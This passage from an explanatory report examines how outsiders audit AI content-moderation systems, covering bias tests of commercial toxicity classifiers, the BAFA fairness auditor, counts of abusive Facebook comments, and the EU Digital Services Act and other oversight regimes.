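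Perspective's low error rates on news comments deserve some suspicion, because its developer, Jigsaw, also published that collection of comments. Perspective scored a random hateful comment there above a random harmless one 97 percent of the time, in line with the 97 to 99 percent that Jigsaw reports from its own tests. On the other three collections it did so between 70 and 83 percent of the time, so a developer's own test, even an honest one, can be a poor guide to how the product will do on other people's posts.

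The services tended to flag harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people. They also missed implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. The worst result was Google's on 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service labelled 385 of the texts as toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

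Error rates like these can mislead if the texts about one group are harder to classify than those about another, so the researchers also compared nearly 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named. In harmless sentences, "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 compared with its majority counterpart, while the wider set of LGBTQ+ terms raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latin Americans usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias.

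The two methods did not always agree. Google's service often flagged harmless text about Muslims, but the paired tests found no large bias against them. The researchers suspect that the errors came from related words, such as "Islam", that the swaps did not include. A paired test is good at showing that a particular word changes the score, but it can miss bias triggered by words that were not swapped.

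The researchers hid different combinations of words in misclassified texts and measured how the score changed, to see which words were responsible. Names of minorities made harmless text more likely to be flagged, and words like "lucky" and "health" made hateful text more likely to be missed. Two of the researchers then reread about 2,000 of the errors. They thought that between 2 and 13 percent of the supposed false alarms, depending on the service, were hateful after all, and that 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses were not. The published error rates are therefore probably a little too high.

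### Measuring unfairness with fewer queries

The word-hiding experiment alone took over a million queries, and for the slower services it meant two weeks of continuous requests. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, describe a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor) that needs far fewer. It estimates how much better a system ranks texts about one group than texts about another:

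gap = AUC for group A − AUC for group B

A group's AUC is the chance that the system scores a random hateful text about that group above a random harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for one group and 0.76 for the other, the gap is 0.14.

The auditor starts with a pool of labelled texts and sends the system a small batch, balanced between the groups. BAFA then trains two small language models to imitate the system's scores. Both must match those scores within a set tolerance, but the training pushes one model towards the largest gap between the groups it can produce and the other towards the smallest. Suppose the gaps end up at 0.24 and 0.04. Both fit the scores so far, so the estimate is the midpoint, 0.14, give or take 0.10.

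To choose the next queries, BAFA calculates for every unsent text

disagreement = |score from the large-gap model − score from the small-gap model|

and sends the texts with the highest values. If one model gives a text 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the system's real score will probably contradict at least one of them. If both give it 0.8, the answer is unlikely to change much. BAFA retrains the two models on the new answers, which brings their gaps closer together, and stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough for the auditor.

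Hartmann and colleagues compared this with random sampling that kept the groups balanced. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

| System tested | Acceptable error in the gap | Queries with BAFA | Queries with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberately biased hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| The same classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
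| GPT-4.1 mini, same task | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

BAFA's largest saving over random sampling was 5,812 queries, a factor of 41, but it came from the easiest case, a classifier that the researchers had biased by flipping labels and that belongs to the same family as the models that imitated it. The number of queries random sampling needed was also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model with no planted bias, BAFA needed about a fifth as many queries as random sampling for the stricter target and about two-thirds as many for the looser one.

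Queries are often cheap. At the 40 cents per 1,000 calls that Microsoft charged in 2024, 5,812 queries would cost a little over two dollars. Labels cost more, and BAFA doesn't reduce the number needed, because every text in the pool must already be labelled as hateful or not and by the group it concerns. The method is most useful where a service limits the rate of requests, where the model is expensive, or where an auditor wants to repeat the test every week. It also requires a numerical score, so an auditor could not use it unmodified on AutoMod, which only blocks a message or lets it through.

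The gap can also be zero when a system treats one group worse. Suppose a system adds 0.2 to the score of every text about one group. The order of the texts within the group stays the same, so its AUC doesn't change and the gap is zero. But more of the group's harmless posts now score above the threshold, and the platform removes them. An auditor who cares about wrongful removals also has to compare the groups at the threshold the platform uses.

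### Counting hateful comments on Facebook

None of these experiments measures what is actually on Facebook. To find out, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group whose count seemed to conflict with Meta's steady prevalence figures, collected nearly 8 million public comments for its June 2026 report *Safety Off*. The comments were on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, and came from the six months before and the six months after Meta loosened its rules and enforcement in January 2025.

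An AI system then flagged comments that were likely to break Meta's rules on threats, hateful conduct or bullying. It applied Meta's current rules to both periods, according to WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026). The system used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1 and was about 79 percent accurate in a manual check, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). If 79 percent is the share of flags that were correct, about 1,600 of the 7,600 comments it flagged as threats in the later period were false alarms.

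Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content. The abusive share of all comments therefore rose less sharply, from about 1.1% to 1.4%.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
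|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

The number of threats quadrupled, while the share of comments that were threats rose by about two-thirds. Bullying did not increase as a share of comments. The raw counts still matter to the politicians who received the threats, but they are a poor measure of how well Meta's moderation works because they also rise when people post more comments.

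The remaining rise in threats and hate is hard to attribute, because the number of violations left up depends on three things:

violations left up = comments posted × share that break the rules × share missed

If Meta caught half of all threats before the change and 17 percent afterwards, the share it missed would have risen from 50 to 83 percent, enough to account for the whole rise that the extra comments don't explain. The same rise would appear if Meta's detection had stayed as good and commenters had become two-thirds more likely to write threats. A change in mood is plausible, since the later period covers the start of President Trump's second term. Nobody outside Meta can separate the two explanations, because the collection doesn't include the comments Meta removed.

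Looser rules should matter less, since the Center judged both periods by the current rules. They could still have an indirect effect. A comment that Meta used to delete and now permits would survive only in the later period, where the AI system might flag it by mistake. People may also write more abuse when they hear that the rules have been loosened.

Some evidence suggests that detection weakened. Ynet reports that Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while removals or reports prompted by users rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Meta had announced that it would rely less on proactive detection, so it probably caught a smaller share of harmful content, but part of the drop may reflect fewer mistaken removals, which Meta had said it wanted to avoid.

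Meta's spokesman told AFP that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", and that Meta couldn't address the report's claims because it hadn't received the report before publication. AFP had sent Meta a copy with its request for comment, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). WIRED had also sent Meta examples of the comments, and many of them disappeared shortly before the report came out. If Meta deleted them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules. Its prevalence figure could still be correct, because it covers views across all of Facebook, and a few tens of thousands of comments on 100 politicians' pages would barely change it.

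An earlier count used the outsider's own definition of a violation. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, says it collected 337,763 comments from the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and sorted them with its own classifier. Antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to nearly 30 after 4 February, The Jerusalem Post reports. Meta replied that its old rules would also have allowed all but one of the published examples, according to JNS. If so, those comments are abuse that Meta has never banned, and they can't show that its enforcement got worse.

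A better design would collect comments within minutes of posting and check later which ones had disappeared. Outsiders could then estimate how much abuse Meta removes after it appears, but not how much it blocks beforehand. Some of the missing comments would also be ones that the commenters or the politicians' staff had deleted.

### What outside tests leave out

A service sold to developers may differ from the system a platform runs. Facebook does not have to use any of the five services tested in *Lost in Moderation*, and a platform that uses one can add its own policy, threshold and human review. The results apply most directly to a small forum that buys a service and keeps the default settings.

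If a researcher posted "We're coming for every last one of you on Thursday" from a new test account, the platform would have no account history to help it judge whether the post was a boast or a threat. Its decision would therefore be weak evidence of how it treats the same post from an established user. Private streams have a similar drawback. They keep strangers from seeing the hate speech, but they also exclude viewers who might have reported it, so *Silencing Empowerment* measured only what Twitch's software does on its own.

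New accounts that post thousands of messages also look like spam. Twitch kept banning the bots even though they stayed within its message rate limits, and the researchers had to create 30 accounts to finish. On a platform that banned accounts faster, they might not have been able to tell whether the platform was reacting to the message or the account.

Models can change between tests, or during one. *Lost in Moderation* repeated two of its three experiments after a few months and got consistent results, but Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose enough about their models and updates for customers to know when a result no longer applied. All of these figures are now about two years old. Repeating the tests would help show whether the figures still hold, but a company that has seen the test posts can correct how its model handles them without fixing the underlying fault, so auditors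 need to keep some examples unpublished.

A platform's terms of service can forbid such tests. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge posting material that broke Twitch's terms. The team relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case in which a US federal court found that breaking a website's terms for research of this kind was not a crime under the main federal hacking law. The ruling doesn't stop a platform from closing test accounts, and it doesn't protect researchers in other countries. Shukla and colleagues told Twitch their findings before publishing, so that it could fix the filter before anyone learned how to get around it.

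## Who has the duty and the access to audit

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators, paid audit firms and some academic researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms. A platform can close a researcher's test accounts, but it can't turn away an auditor who has this right. Very large platforms are those that about a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. They include the platforms run by Meta, TikTok and X, and the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

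The possible auditors of such a platform differ in what they can see and in whose money they depend on.

| Auditor | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Who pays | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own teams | Posts, prompts, scores, logs and appeals | The platform's management | The platform | Whatever management allows |
| The model's supplier | Training data and its own tests, and the platform's posts only as far as the contract allows | Its management and customers | Its customers | Only what the contract provides |
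| A paid audit firm | Data and systems relevant to the duties it audits | The platform, its client, though regulators read the report | The platform | Access to data and premises |
| The European Commission | Whatever it needs to check compliance | The EU's courts and Parliament | Partly the platforms, through a yearly fee | Data, explanations, inspections and fines |
| Vetted academic researchers | Data approved for one project | Their institutions and funders | Research funders | Data, through a national regulator |
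| The Oversight Board | Appeals, cases Meta refers and whatever else Meta shares | Its charter and trustees | Meta, through a trust | Changes to Meta's decisions on individual posts |
| Civil society groups | Public posts, users' complaints and leaks | Their boards and supporters | Mostly donors | Nothing directly |

The platform's own teams have the most access, and Meta's published accuracy figures depend on their work. But their employer benefits when a model looks ready, and management can keep a bad result private. Civil society groups don't have that conflict of interest, though they have causes of their own, and their access is so limited that some of their best evidence comes from leaks. EFF traces the 77 percent error figure for Arabic posts to documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, took from Meta.

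### Published figures and the public database

Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to describe their automated moderation at least once a year. They must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

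Neither article sets a minimum accuracy. A platform would meet its reporting duty if it truthfully reported that half its removals were wrong, but it might still be breaking Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately.

The figures also come from the companies themselves. Zornetta (2026) cites Ben Wagner and Lubos Kuklis's objection that the data in voluntary transparency reports is unverified and that the companies choose the categories in which they present it. Wagner has argued that an independent body outside the regulator should verify such data. The DSA has since made reports compulsory and the EU has standardised their format, but each platform still draws and labels its own samples.

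Article 24 also requires platforms to send the reasons for their moderation decisions, without personal data, to the EU's public database. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* cites an analysis of the database in which automated tools made 97 percent of detections on major platforms, and software alone made more than half of the decisions to remove content. PwC, a consultancy, advises companies on this work, so it has an interest in how the market looks.

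The database can't reliably show which of those decisions an LLM made. The DSA requires platforms to disclose their use of "automated means", a term that covers both keyword lists and LLMs. A platform may name the model in its written explanation but doesn't have to. The share of fully automated decisions should rise if Meta gives a model work that human reviewers did, but the entries don't have to change if it replaces an old classifier with an LLM.

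The database doesn't include the posts either, so an outsider can count removals but can't judge whether any of them was right. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) also found that the database and the platforms' reports contain inconsistent data and too little detail.

### Risk assessments, audits and data for researchers

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections and public security. Platforms must consider their moderation systems in the assessment, so it should cover both the threats a model leaves up and the lawful speech it removes. Article 35 then requires them to reduce those risks, for instance by testing their algorithms or changing how they handle reports.

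Besides the yearly assessment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to assess risks before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Giving half of all human review requests to LLMs would arguably qualify. Meta could reply that it was only improving an existing process, but a regulator can ask for the assessment and its supporting documents, which the platform must keep for at least three years.

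Article 37 of the DSA requires the platform to pay an outside firm to audit it at least once a year. According to Prighter, the audit covers all of the platform's duties in the DSA's main chapter, so it includes Article 14. That gives the firm grounds to test whether a model applies the rules evenly, as well as whether the platform published a number. The firm's fee can't depend on the result, and in the previous year the firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters it audits.

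The European Commission (2023) adopted detailed rules for how firms carry out these audits. Platforms have to give the firm information about their IT systems, their data sources and how their algorithms interact, according to the copy on Eurlexa. If the firm's opinion is not fully positive, the firm recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

A yearly audit is slow for software that changes every few months. By the time a report on the past year appears, the platform may have replaced the model it describes, as Meta did when it moved from Gemini to Muse Spark. An auditor can keep the labelled posts and run them through each new model, which takes only hours once people have labelled them.

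Academics can get platforms' internal data under Article 40. They apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for Meta and TikTok is Ireland. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* lists the conditions, which include belonging to a research organisation, being independent of commercial interests and disclosing funding. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a request for the data. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Lawmakers hoped the research would produce evidence about possible threats to society and democracy linked to these platforms, according to Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*.

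A good request for moderation data would cover a random sample of removed posts and another of posts left up, with the model version, prompt, score and final action for each. Native speakers could then label both samples without seeing the platform's decisions, and researchers could use the labels to estimate wrongful removals and misses in that language. However, the research has to concern risks in the EU, so a team could study Arabic posts by people in France but would struggle to justify a request about Tanzania.

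### What regulators have acted on

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover and order it to change its practices. It has used these powers mostly on other matters. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, draws its lessons from cases on children's safety and addictive design. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

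The most relevant action so far concerns the complaint process. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments to change this and made them legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to comply. Peers calls such commitments in effect a settlement, because they let a platform avoid a fine.

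According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20. People who appeal against the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. If the campaigner lived in the EU, she could use the text box to say that Thursday was polling day and attach her leaflet.

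None of this makes the model's first decision more accurate, and Meta could still give a full explanation to software that handles it badly. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) calls the improvements superficial and points out that the problem of wrongful account suspensions remains unsolved.

The audits have added little public evidence about LLM moderators so far. Audit reports on other duties, such as the limits on profiling children and on targeted advertising, have been significantly inconsistent, so favourable opinions from two firms may not mean the same thing.

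The European Commission is reviewing how well the DSA works. It began collecting evidence on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. It lists complaint systems and out-of-court disputes among the provisions it will examine, but not accuracy reports, audits or researchers' access. The list isn't exhaustive, and anyone can raise those topics until 22 January 2027.

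### The Oversight Board's view from inside

Meta's Oversight Board has seen more of the company's LLM moderation than most outsiders. Days after Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). In return, they asked for regular audits based on the system's actual performance, continuous independent review, and publication of Meta's test results. They wanted the results to include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

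In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a call for comments published on 1 October, the Oversight Board says it has had "early, confidential access" to the deployment. The public has not had this access. The Board is using what it learned to write guidance for the whole industry, and asked the public how platforms should route difficult cases to people, prevent bias and invented output, and test and audit their models. As of early December, the Board does not appear to have published the guidance.

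Confidentiality may have let the Oversight Board see prompts and failures that Meta would never publish. But industry-wide guidance is not an audit of Meta, and readers may be unable to tell which warnings come from faults the Board saw at Meta. It also matters whether the Board could choose the test posts or only saw results Meta had selected, which the call for comments doesn't specify.

The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it can only make recommendations on policy and systems. It made more than 300 between 2020 and 2025, and Meta carried out about 75 percent of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good record for advice, though the count gives a small clarification the same weight as an expensive reform. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for public measures of how well it protects elections.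 In October 2026, the Board said Meta still had no measures that showed whether its enforcement worked, and mostly cited totals such as the number of accounts removed.

The Board also depends on Meta for money. Meta has committed funds through 2028, including a top-up that MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts at $13 million. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, the Board's co-chair Carozza explains in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, so Meta can't take it back after an unwelcome decision, though it can choose not to fund the Board again.

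In May 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the funding significantly and was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. One option under discussion was a new body that would do similar work for other technology companies. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, and the industry guidance fits that effort.

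None of this shows that the Board has softened its criticism because of money, and its October statement on elections was blunt. The more immediate danger is that, with fewer staff and referrals, the Board will examine less of the moderation system as that system makes a growing share of the decisions.

### Britain and the United States

In the UK, the campaigner's country, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom can demand information from a platform, require a report by an outside expert at the platform's expense, and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also order the largest services to publish transparency reports on subjects it chooses. It can therefore demand an LLM's error rates, but the Act doesn't put platforms under a standing duty to publish them for each language, as Article 42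 does.

The British law mainly addresses misses, since its central duties concern illegal content and the protection of children. Platforms must also consider users' freedom of expression and run a complaints procedure, but Ofcom doesn't decide individual complaints. A 2025 law allows ministers to set up a scheme to give researchers access to data.

The United States has no general federal law that requires platforms to publish their moderation error rates or submit to a moderation audit. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up. The First Amendment also limits what a state can demand. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed can be protected expression.

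In the United States, the First Amendment may limit what platforms can be required to disclose. California required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. A law that required platforms to report only their precision, meaning the share of flagged posts that broke the platform's own rules, might be easier to defend because it would require a fact rather than an opinion. But a platform could still object that deciding whether a post is hateful takes judgment.

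### What campaigners want, and where they differ

EFF's eight recommendations start from the position that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. EFF wants companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, let users add context to appeals and have people decide them. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the system's accuracy. Its only two direct requests to lawmakers are that they not mandate automated moderation and not dictate a platform's design to favour or disfavour particular speech.

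ECNL also opposes mandatory automation but wants governments to require more: human oversight, published accuracy rates and human rights impact assessments. Companies would complete the assessments before deploying a model and repeat them while using it. People from the affected communities would take part, and the public could review the results.

CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, is more concerned about misses. Its submission to the Oversight Board, CyberWell (2026), describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, used because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* gives other examples from the submission, including Arabic posts with dots between words to evade filters, and comments whose meaning depends on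 the news story above them. CyberWell wants models to use context and specialists' knowledge, and to enforce the rules equally on accounts with many followers.

All three groups could support giving a model more context, because context can reduce both wrongful removals and misses. They are more likely to disagree about where to set the threshold once the model has it. Suppose 100,000 posts contain the juice-box emoji and 500 of them are antisemitic.

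| Setting | Antisemitic posts removed | Antisemitic posts missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 400 | 100 | 995 |
| Strict | 450 | 50 | 1,990 |

The strict setting halves the misses but doubles the wrongful removals. Auditors with accurate counts would recommend the strict setting if they counted only misses, and the cautious setting if they counted only wrongful removals. An audit can inform the decision about how many parents' posts about packed lunches a platform should lose to catch 50 more attacks, but the decision itself is a value judgment.

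Jokes raise the same difficulty. CyberWell describes videos that present Holocaust denial as comedy, for example by calculating how long it would take to bake six million pizzas. A model that learns to ignore a "comedy" label will catch more of these videos but will probably also remove more real satire.

Protecting prominent accounts also brings the two concerns into conflict. If Meta had a person review every large account before suspending it, as the Board wanted for No Kings, it would suspend fewer accounts by mistake, but a popular account that spread hatred would also stay up while it waited for review. A platform could limit the damage by giving the reviewer a short deadline.

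### The platforms' objections

Platforms have four main objections to outside scrutiny, and the DSA accommodates all of them to some extent. One is that abusers will use whatever an audit reveals. This is a good reason not to publish exact prompts and thresholds, since a spammer could rewrite a post until it scored just below the limit. Error rates are much less useful to abusers, though they could exploit a very low recall in one language by posting in that language. A platform can give such a figure to the regulator at once and publish it after fixing the problem. Abusers also learn a lot without an audit, as the dotted Arabic posts suggest.

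Privacy is a stronger objection, because a sample of removed posts will include people's medical histories, details of their sexuality and accusations against neighbours. Removing names helps only a little when the text itself identifies someone. It is safer to let approved researchers read the posts on a secure system and take away only totals. Other researchers then can't easily check their labels, so at least two teams should independently label the same part of the sample.

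The cost of an audit depends mainly on whether the auditor looks for wrongful removals or misses. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 removed posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages and has three people read every post. At 100 posts an hour and €50 an hour, that takes 720 hours and costs €36,000. If about 90 percent of the removals were correct, the estimate of precision for each language would be accurate to within about two percentage points. If misses are as rare as on the invented platform, finding about 100 per language requires three people to read each of 50,000 random posts per language, which takes 36,000 hours and costs €1.8 million. Weighted sampling would reduce the bill and long videos would increase it. A company the size of Meta could pay either sum every year but a small forum could not, which is a good argument for the DSA's lighter rules for smaller companies.

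Platforms treat prompts, training data and model designs as trade secrets. They can remove confidential information from published audit reports, and can ask a regulator to amend a researcher's request that would expose it. An auditor can measure error rates without copying the model, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the results. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says platforms have often refused to give details of their automation or made misleading statements about it. Their claims of secrecy are therefore harder to accept when no regulator has checked them.

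### When the model belongs to another company

Suppose a platform rents a model whose developer told its labellers to mark every unclear threat as a threat. The platform's prompt exempts campaign slogans, but the model still removes a campaigner's slogan. The platform made the decision, but the cause was the developer's training, which the platform may know nothing about.

The DSA's rules on explanations, complaints, risk assessment and audits apply to the platform, and renting a model doesn't transfer those duties to the model's supplier. This is fair to the user, who dealt only with the platform. It is also reasonable towards the platform, which chose the model, the threshold and the penalty, and could have tested the model on its own posts first.

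But an audit of the platform may never find the cause of an error, because the platform can hand over its prompts, logs and thresholds but not training data it has never had. Under Article 40, the platform can ask the regulator to amend a researcher's request for data it can't access. A company that builds its own model, as Meta has done with Muse Spark, has a much weaker case for saying it lacks access.

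The supplier has fewer duties to the people whose posts its model moderates. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. This information need not include how often a model misclassifies campaign slogans. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, Peers reports, so OpenAI now has audit duties for that service. Those duties don't obviously cover an OpenAI model that another company uses to moderate posts.

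ECNL warns that this arrangement splits accountability and leaves users with little recourse. It says the platform and the model supplier both have responsibilities. Platforms, it says, should negotiate contracts with performance standards, audit rights and clear liability for harm. It also recommends using several models, so that a platform can leave a supplier that won't fix a fault. EFF wants companies to audit their vendors regularly.

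A sensible division of responsibility would make the platform accountable for every moderation decision, and the supplier accountable to the platform and the regulator for what only the supplier can know or change. The supplier would have to disclose known weaknesses, announce updates before they take effect and investigate errors that customers report. The platform would have to restore a campaigner's wrongly removed post without waiting for the supplier to retrain the model.

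An auditor can often tell which company has to fix wrongful removals by running the same wrongly removed posts through the platform's model with several differently worded prompts, then through another model with the original prompt. If new wording fixes the errors, the platform can correct them itself. If they persist under every prompt but disappear with the other model, the first model's training is the more likely cause. If they persist in every test, the models may share a flaw, or the platform's rule may be unclear.

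Large platforms can insist on contracts that allow such tests. Smaller ones have little bargaining power, especially since the companies that dominate foundation models also develop most LLM moderation systems, as ECNL notes. A regulator could instead require the supplier to fund one independent audit and give the results to every platform that rents the model. Each platform would then test only its own prompt and threshold.
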